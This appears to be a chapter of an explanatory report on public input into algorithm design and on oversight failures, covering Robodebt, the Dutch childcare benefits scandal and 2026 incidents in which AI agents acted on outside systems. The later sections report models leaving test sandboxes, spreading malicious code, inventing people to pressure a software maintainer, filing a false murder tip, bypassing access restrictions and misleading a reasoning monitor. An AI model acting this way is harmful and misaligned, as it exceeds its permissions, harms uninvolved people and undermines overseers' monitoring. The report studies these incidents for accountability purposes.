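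These visitors chose to take part after hearing of the site, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. With 40 million answers, random error is tiny, but a large sample does not correct for the absence of people such as elderly pedestrians.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including Awad and Rahwan, turned the answers into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They took 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million visitors, about 14 each, and estimated how much weight each visitor gave to each feature. They averaged these weights into one model. If one visitor gives age a weight of 1 and obeying the traffic light a weight of 3, and another gives them 3 and 1, the averaged model gives each a weight of 2. In a new dilemma, the car would use the model to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

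Because every outcome gets a single score, the results cannot form a cycle, as majority votes can when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But averaging assumes that we can compare how strongly different people feel, and 14 quick answers are weak evidence of the strength of anyone's feelings.

### What forced choices measure

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that adding them up does not produce an ethical reason. If most survey respondents would save a doctor before a homeless person, a self-driving car that followed their preference would have their prejudice built in.

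The Moral Machine's dilemmas also left out the option of treating lives equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that most people wanted cars to do this when they could choose it. Moral Machine visitors had to choose between the characters, so those who thought status should not matter could only express this by choosing inconsistently. The outcomes were also certain, whereas a real car has to act on rough probabilities and can usually just brake.

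In a reply quoted in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad says the original purpose was "purely descriptive". This is a fair defence of the survey but not of the voting system, which was meant to make decisions. Other researchers have since used the data to test language models and robots, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* objects to using such dilemmas as a benchmark. A benchmark needs known right answers, and people disagree about the right answers to dilemmas.

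Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan have a better reply to the complaint that the dilemmas are unrealistic. A car that keeps slightly further from trucks and closer to cyclists shifts a small risk from its passenger to the cyclists. Over millions of journeys, such choices decide who dies, even if no car ever faces a dilemma. This reply seems right for choices between passengers and pedestrians, but it doesn't justify asking about social status, which has no obvious bearing on lane position. Visitors to the site were also never asked about small risks.

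No carmaker is publicly known to have adopted the results. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out choosing between people by age or gender in unavoidable crashes, although the survey's respondents preferred to spare the young.

### Models that vote on food donations

WeBuildAI asked far fewer people about a decision they knew well. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, including Noothigattu, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A dispatcher had to decide which organisation got each donation, and the nearest was often not the neediest. The participants were the nonprofit's staff, recipients, volunteers and donors.

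The procedure, published in 2019, worked roughly as follows:

1. Participants discussed which factors should count, such as travel time, local poverty, access to food and the time since an organisation last received a donation.
2. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients, and software learned a model of their preferences from the choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule.
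3. Participants looked at how the models behaved and picked the one that represented them best.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients.
5. The system combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes as a positional voting method: the higher a model ranks a recipient, the more points the recipient gets. Some groups' votes counted more than others', and participants had a say in how much.
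6. The dispatcher would see the highest-ranked recipients, with an explanation, and make the final choice.

Suppose there are three possible recipients, and a first place earns two points and a second place one. In this invented example, each group's models agree and the weights add up to 10:

| Group (weight) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (4) | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Recipients (3) | School | Shelter | Pantry |
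| Volunteers (2) | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Donors (1) | Pantry | School | Shelter |

The school wins with 13 points, ahead of the shelter with 11 and the pantry with 6. If only first choices counted, the shelter would win with 4 votes out of 10. The researchers themselves chose the Borda rule, which favours options that nobody ranks last. This is probably sensible for a charity that depends on keeping volunteers and donors involved.

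Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident in the models they had built and thought the process was fair. When tested on records of past donations, the combined algorithm also distributed food more fairly than the dispatchers had. Building the models also helped by exposing inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can align an algorithm's output with local values.

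This is the strongest evidence that people can state preferences precisely enough for software to use. But the conditions were favourable, because the participants knew the work, broadly shared a goal and dealt with an organisation that wanted their answers. Nobody has shown that the method works for fraud scores, where claimants' interests conflict with a savings target.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

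Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

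Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, but only 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.

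Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. With 90% support in both groups, a statement scores 0.81. With 99% in one group and 70% in the other, it scores 0.69, even if the first group is twice as large, so that 89% of all participants agree. The cutoff was about 0.72, because this gave the public's constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

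*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because the scoring protects a large minority that votes as a bloc. But it doesn't protect a small one. If wheelchair users made up 3% of each group and only they opposed a statement, the statement would still score 0.94.

About half the concepts in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and about equally good at language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that whether models follow individual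 principles was still an open question.

Participants mostly agreed with one another, which is encouraging but partly reflects how the exercise worked. People easily agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind, but it is harder to agree on what it should do when an honest answer would be unkind. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, whereas Rahwan's proposal was largely about negotiating these trade-offs.

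The researchers decided what to remove, how to merge similar statements and where to set the cutoff. The model trained on the public's principles was an experiment, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

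*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to test the Model Spec, its existing rulebook for how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 sensitive prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec.

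OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random ranking would have agreed 50% of the time. Some of the agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Model Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

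Researchers and a second AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

One good reason for such a review is that participants considered each prompt separately, so someone who ranked a persuasive political message first was not asked to consider a million such messages. But a company that selects the prompts, interprets the answers and rules on the proposals keeps control at every stage, which is consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

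### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Survey participants answer alone and usually quickly. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a small group by lottery, give it time and access to experts, and ask for recommendations. A deliberative poll also gives participants information and a chance to discuss it, but measures their opinions instead of asking them to agree on a text.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records how one Swiss university chose the members of its assembly. The university wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days over two weekends, and a weighted lottery picked 40. The lottery corrected some imbalances, such as too many graduates among the volunteers, but it couldn't correct for whatever made those 177 people, 2.5% of those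 invited, willing to take part.

According to Barrett and Greene, organisers in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, mailed 15,000 letters and hand-delivered another 250 to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. The organisers selected 40 residents for an assembly. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 met over three weekends that spring. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

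Stanford University ran two deliberative polls in late 2025, both reported by its Deliberative Democracy Lab. *People Shaping AI* covers a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* concerns Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The second poll had control groups, which help separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of that month's news.

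| Event | Who took part | Topic or result | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 people | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent audit body | Swiss politicians, who made no commitment |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29 people | 35 recommendations, on transparency and human oversight among other things | The county council |
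| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Support for agents in low-risk tasks, and more openness to risky ones if users approve final actions | Each company |
| Colorado's law, October 2025 | 254 people, plus 340 in control groups | Jobs, healthcare, housing and the duties of developers and deployers | Lawmakers |

The Swiss participants viewed AI more favourably after the event than before it. This change is somewhat suspect because the university's AI centre organised the event, partly funded it and supplied the main expert, although participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They still opposed letting AI make decisions for them.

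Their proposals mostly concern institutions and education, so a parliament could use them but an engineer could not. The forum on agents came closer to producing a design rule, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes what participants wanted without naming any product that Meta changed.

### Sending an AI agent to deliberate

Few people can attend a four-day assembly for every algorithm that affects them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. The approach resembles WeBuildAI, except that the agents talk to each other instead of just voting.

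In the main experiment, 746 people divided a budget for AI safety among four priorities by joining a discussion themselves, sending an AI agent, or being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The other members of the discussion were AI agents even when a person joined, so the experiment did not compare agents with a human assembly.

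Anthis and colleagues also ran almost 6,000 discussions with simulated people, and measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted. For example, someone who wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and gets 25/25/25/25 has a match of 80%, because 20% of the money was allocated differently. Agents gained more influence for the people they represented if those people told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Influence also depended on the underlying model. If such a system made real decisions, people with better agents or better instructions would get more of what they wanted.

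An earlier part of the study asked agents to write a policy in words. They agreed at the earliest possible moment every time, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. The public's constitution may have drawn so much agreement because it, too, didn't force trade-offs between priorities.

### What people say about human oversight

Representative surveys cover more people with simpler questions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,500 or so in summer 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents chose among four levels of control, from humans alone to AI alone, for seven kinds of decision. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%. The increase shows that survey results can become outdated in 18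 months, but two surveys can't establish that ChatGPT caused it.

Such changes are a good reason to repeat the same questions. In the Netherlands, the AlgoSoc research consortium interviewed members of a long-running household panel five times between March 2024 and May 2026, around 4,000 each time. AlgoSoc asks whether more automated decision-making in the news media, courts and healthcare would be useful, risky or fairer, and which values matter most in such systems. A hospital or court can use the answers to judge whether the public supports its use of automation, but they are little help in deciding how many minutes a reviewer should spend on a file.

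In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten of more than 1,000 participants from several continents preferred AI agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. These stated preferences may not predict what people do. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of the agent's requests, and many experienced users switch the requests off. Those users were mostly doing software work rather than tasks like moving their savings, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But a company that relied only on the survey would probably ask for permission too often.

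People may value the right to human intervention without knowing they have it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* reports a 2025 survey in which nearly two in five respondents were unaware of this right under Article 22.

Poll results also depend on how questions are worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll for an advocacy group in which voters of both parties wanted the public to decide the future of AI. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, which gives politicians little reason to act on their other answers.

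### When the answer has consequences

A public body can agree beforehand to follow the result of a public deliberation. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a committee of citizens who chose the kinds of impact that funded projects should have. Their choices became settings in an algorithm that divided a virtual budget among the participants and their chosen values to decide which projects received money. Each participant got a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share. This works for a fixed sum that someone is willing to hand over, but few agencies would give up control of a fraud score in the same way.

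Snohomish County chose a weaker commitment that would be easier to copy. The council keeps the decision, but according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, the council is expected to say which of the assembly's proposals it will implement, which it will not, and why. In July 2026, council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. The assembly can dispute the council's reasons but cannot punish the council, so only part of what Bovens calls accountability is present.

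Other proposals concern who should convene the public. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a global assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, which she argues could slow the development of dangerous systems (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). Independence would stop a company from choosing the questions, as OpenAI did, but no government would be obliged to carry out the assembly's decisions.

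*The Right to AI* warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations produce no tangible result. The people most likely to stop responding are those who never expected anyone to listen.

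## Case reports of oversight that failed

From late 2016, thousands of Australians told their government that its new debt-collection program, known as Robodebt, had made mistakes in their cases. The government kept the program running for almost three more years before conceding that debts of this kind were unlawful. Inquiries into Robodebt and a Dutch benefits scandal, and published reports on AI agents that acted on outside systems in 2026, give far more detail about individual failures than an override rate can. This section describes what outsiders could see in each case, who had to answer for the failure, what the overseers could have done and what ended the harm.

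### A year's pay divided by 26

People on Australian income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office mostly had employers' figures for a whole year. The Robodebt program compared the two. If they differed and the person did not explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, often all 26 in the year.

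Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. While out of work, the person correctly reports no earnings and receives $500. Their pay for the year is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. The program uses that average as their earnings for each fortnight on benefits, which would entitle them to only $300. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights without work and bills the person $2,600, although they owe nothing.

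Another person might earn a steady $500 a fortnight all year, hide it, and claim the full benefit for 13 fortnights. That person really would owe $2,600, and would also have an annual total of $13,000. An algorithm that has only the annual figure can't distinguish these two people. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who gave the inquiry an expert report, wrote in The Conversation that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time work, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

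Before Robodebt, staff handled such mismatches by hand and could ask the employer for payslips. They had time for about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016 the automated system was sending out about 20,000 letters a week. The government achieved this mainly by shifting the investigation to the person under suspicion, who might have to find payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier.

Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, reports that the Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The average was about $4,000 each, a large sum for someone on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices testified to the inquiry.

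### Why nobody stopped Robodebt

The government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted that finding in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the commission's report came out.

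By early 2017 journalists and campaigners had worked out the algorithm's averaging and explained it in public, but the government kept its legal advice secret for much longer. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the cabinet approved the scheme in 2015, its papers mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law. An outside law firm also concluded in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the firm's advice in draft.

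The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) has a section on checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme, including the government's lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The tribunal came closest, repeatedly rejecting debts based on averaged income, but each decision cancelled only one person's debt. These first-level decisions were not published, and the department did not appeal them, so it avoided a more authoritative ruling that others could have relied on. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal could question the department and reverse a decision, but it could not hold anyone accountable for the policy.

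The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and mostly recommended better letters and more help for the people who received them. Holmes found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. An oversight body that depends on those it oversees for information can reach a wrong conclusion even if it works conscientiously.

Some staff also saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 explaining how the new process produced false debts. Taylor had the knowledge and motivation that Sterz and colleagues look for in an overseer, but no power to stop the scheme. Having caseworkers review every file again would not have helped much if managers had told them to average the income themselves.

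A lawsuit ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, who had received a debt notice, sued the government in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid organisation, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid. According to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the prime minister apologised in June 2020, and the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million, after the Royal Commission had uncovered what officials knew.

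Action against individual officials came much later. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended civil or criminal proceedings against some people, and in 2024 a separate investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Holmes also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. Expert review of Robodebt would have taken little effort, since an expert can see within minutes what is wrong with dividing annual income by 26. But it would not have stopped officials who already knew about the legal problem.

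### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The model was separate from SyRI, the system that the court in The Hague stopped.

The reviewers were in much the same position as the imaginary caseworker who sees only a number. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an official received a high-risk application with no information about why the model had picked it. An official who doesn't know what to look for may take the score itself as a sign that something is wrong. A thorough search of almost any family's paperwork might turn up a missing signature, but when the official finds one, the model seems to have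 been right.

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant was Dutch. The tax authority did not need this information to decide who was entitled to the benefit, and the regulator called its use discriminatory. Neither a parent who received a letter nor the reviewer could have discovered it, but someone with access to the list of indicators could have found it in minutes.

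The consequences were so severe because of how the authority applied the law, not because of the model. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90%. The family receives €9,000 and should pay the other €1,000, but can prove that it paid only €800. Its proven costs are then €9,800, which entitle it to €8,820, so a proportionate authority would reclaim €180. The Dutch authority reclaimed the whole €9,000, 50 times as much. It also refused many parents payment plans because, often with little evidence, it held that they had acted with intent or gross negligence.

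The model selected only some of the victims. In one well-known investigation, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The model selected people for a process that was already unjust, and it selected people without Dutch nationality more often. It is therefore misleading to say that an algorithm ruined tens of thousands of families.

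A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report a month later, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed the tax authority and the cabinet, but also parliament and the administrative courts. Parliament had passed the harsh rules and demanded action after an earlier fraud scandal. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and changed its position only in October 2019. This casts doubt on Green's proposal that elected bodies approve algorithms in advance, since the Dutch parliament would probably have approved this one in 2013.

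As in Australia, a government lawyer had seen the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly towards the parents in the Eindhoven case and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the public learned of the memo only years later. The parents' lawyer, a few persistent members of parliament and journalists from two news organisations brought the affair to light.

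The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The government has recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and promised them at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality. Because the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another, it was more useful as a public finding than as a deterrent.

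### AI agents on outside systems

In the AI incidents of 2026, most of the people at risk did not know that a system was acting on them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

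The models had been doing hacking exercises. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

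The fuller assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September describes in unusual detail how the company found these cases. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set that also had internet access. While gathering material for an outside investigator in August, staff noticed the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January. They then searched 481 million records. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found nothing else as serious.

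The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anyone watching could have stopped the runs, but no human took part while the models worked.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had said the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the simulation, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In September it said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed". Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the conduct as reckless and the reasoning as biased towards finishing the task.

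Some oversight monitors read a model's reasoning to judge whether it is doing something wrong. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, one that reviews reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. That is encouraging, but monitors can catch an incident more easily when their designers already know about it.

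### An alert on a Tuesday morning

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

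The maintainer refused. Nobody had appointed them to oversee an AI model, and they did not know they were dealing with one of AISI's tests. But they could read the code, had full authority to reject it, and cared about the project. They therefore met nearly all the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, and more of them than most official overseers do.

AISI noticed the conduct on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The conduct had started on 25 July, and AISI accepts that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner. It also accepts that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Any approval given in advance can become outdated in this way, even at an organisation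 whose job is to assess such risks.

AISI published its account a week after the alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because other agents misbehaved with correct ones.

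In October, AISI (2026) then investigated why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers, and warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder.

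Newer Claude models attacked less often in these simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. In Anthropic's own simulation of its worst incident, two newer models did serious harm in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

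### A false tip about a murder

One incident drew the angriest response even though it was the mildest. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model used the form to say that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

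Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But these instructions did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to anticipate every harmful one, which is hard when the agent chooses its own tasks on random pages. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because a model that could only read pages could not have sent the false tip.

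The police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when the police checked their records, they found that the message had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

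A spam filter therefore prevented the harm without anyone knowing there was harm to prevent. This was partly luck, because a better-written message might have reached a detective, who could have spent days on it or contacted the victim's family. A filter strict enough to stop every such message would also stop some from nervous witnesses who leave out their names.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required payment or a token. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without names, readers cannot ask the people affected whether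 the effects were minimal. The Philadelphia case is the exception, because the police spoke publicly.

### Who answers for an agent

Responsibility for the false tip is fairly easy to assign, since Anthropic built the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test. It is harder to assign for the hacking exercises, because another company built all four, Anthropic commissioned them and supplied the models, and the models carried out the attacks. In the AISI case, a public body chose the conditions, while Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models with some safeguards turned off. Each of these organisations could point to another's contribution, but in their reports they mostly accepted responsibility for their own.

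In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame. These runs had no such operator, so people might blame the model instead. Calling Mythos 5 reckless is useful because it describes the behaviour engineers need to fix. But a model cannot compensate anyone or lose its job, so somebody still has to be accountable for deploying it.

It is less clear whom these organisations had to answer to. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies whose websites were involved. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, which already had evaluators embedded there, and gave it access to employees and records. But nobody compelled anyone to give evidence, as Holmes did in Australia.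 Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them.

The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, a suspicion that Pinsent Masons reports from some commentators. AISI sells nothing, the police found the false tip in their own records, and the software platform GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Anthropic also published the complete record of its worst incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation. A more realistic concern is what the companies leave out or have not yet found.

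In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced monitoring that can block an action as it happens, end the task and alert a person. After the October cases, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding real-time monitoring of tests.

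### Ignored warnings and missing warnings

The public bodies did not act on the warnings they had, whereas the AI organisations, which either had no warning or missed it, acted quickly once they knew about the problem.

| Case | Early warning inside the organisation | What stopped it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Lawyers' advice, late 2014 | Lawsuit, November 2019 | Almost five years |
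| Dutch childcare benefits | Legal adviser's memo, March 2017 | Change in case law, October 2019, under pressure from press and parliament | About two and a half years |
| AISI's test | Security alert, 28 July 2026 | Staff shut down the runs | About an hour |
| False police tip | None known at the time | Spam filter | None |

These failures need different remedies. Better monitoring would have shortened the AI incidents, but it would have done little for Robodebt, where the tribunal had already told the department what was wrong. Someone outside the department needed the power to see the legal advice and suspend the scheme. A rule stopping any automated process after a certain number of lost appeals might have ended it in 2017.

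These cases are too different to show whether AI companies are more responsible than governments. Stopping Robodebt meant giving up savings that ministers had already put in the budget and admitting that they had taken money unlawfully, while stopping a test means losing a few days' work. A fair comparison would be an AI company that discovers a similar fault in a product earning billions, which none of these reports covers.

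The cases also differ in whether the victims could complain. Benefit claimants knew something had gone wrong and complained, but officials did not believe them or told them to prove it. The Philadelphia police never saw the message, so they could not complain about it. When agents act on outsiders who don't notice, the operator cannot rely on complaints to reveal the harm and has to look for it.

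### How a failure happened and how often

A good inquiry can show how a failure happened. Holmes could trace a piece of legal advice from one official to the next and ask each of them under oath what they did with it. An experiment or an override rate could not have shown that the cabinet's papers left out the legal problem.

Even a thousand-page report provides little evidence of how common such failures are. Suppose a country runs 200 automated schemes and its lawyers object to 40 of them. Managers ignore all 40 objections, and two of those schemes become scandals. Inquiries into the two scandals would both find an ignored legal warning, although 95% of the ignored warnings led to no scandal. Lawyers' objections may still be a good predictor of scandal, since none of the other 160 schemes failed, but the two inquiries couldn't show that.

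AISI's report comes closer to giving a rate because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did so in their 44 runs. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run could lead to others. The rates also come from hacking exercises with safeguards off, so they are very weak evidence of how an agent that books flights would behave.

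Inquiries can also have trouble separating the harm a system caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Dutch authorities had taken more than 1,600 children of parents affected by the benefits scandal into care, and many people blamed the scandal. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had increased the number of children taken into care. Because this finding is an average, the debts may still have been decisive for some families, and those parents' accounts remain good evidence of what happened to them.

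Inquiries rarely examine oversight that worked. If a lawyer's objection had stopped Robodebt in 2014, the only record would be a memo, and the public knows about the maintainer's refusal only because other things went wrong in the same test. Aviation collects reports of near misses as well as crashes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers can report dangerous situations that ended safely. A similar system for algorithms could record what the maintainer noticed in the code and why they were suspicious, which would help the next person who receives a similar request.
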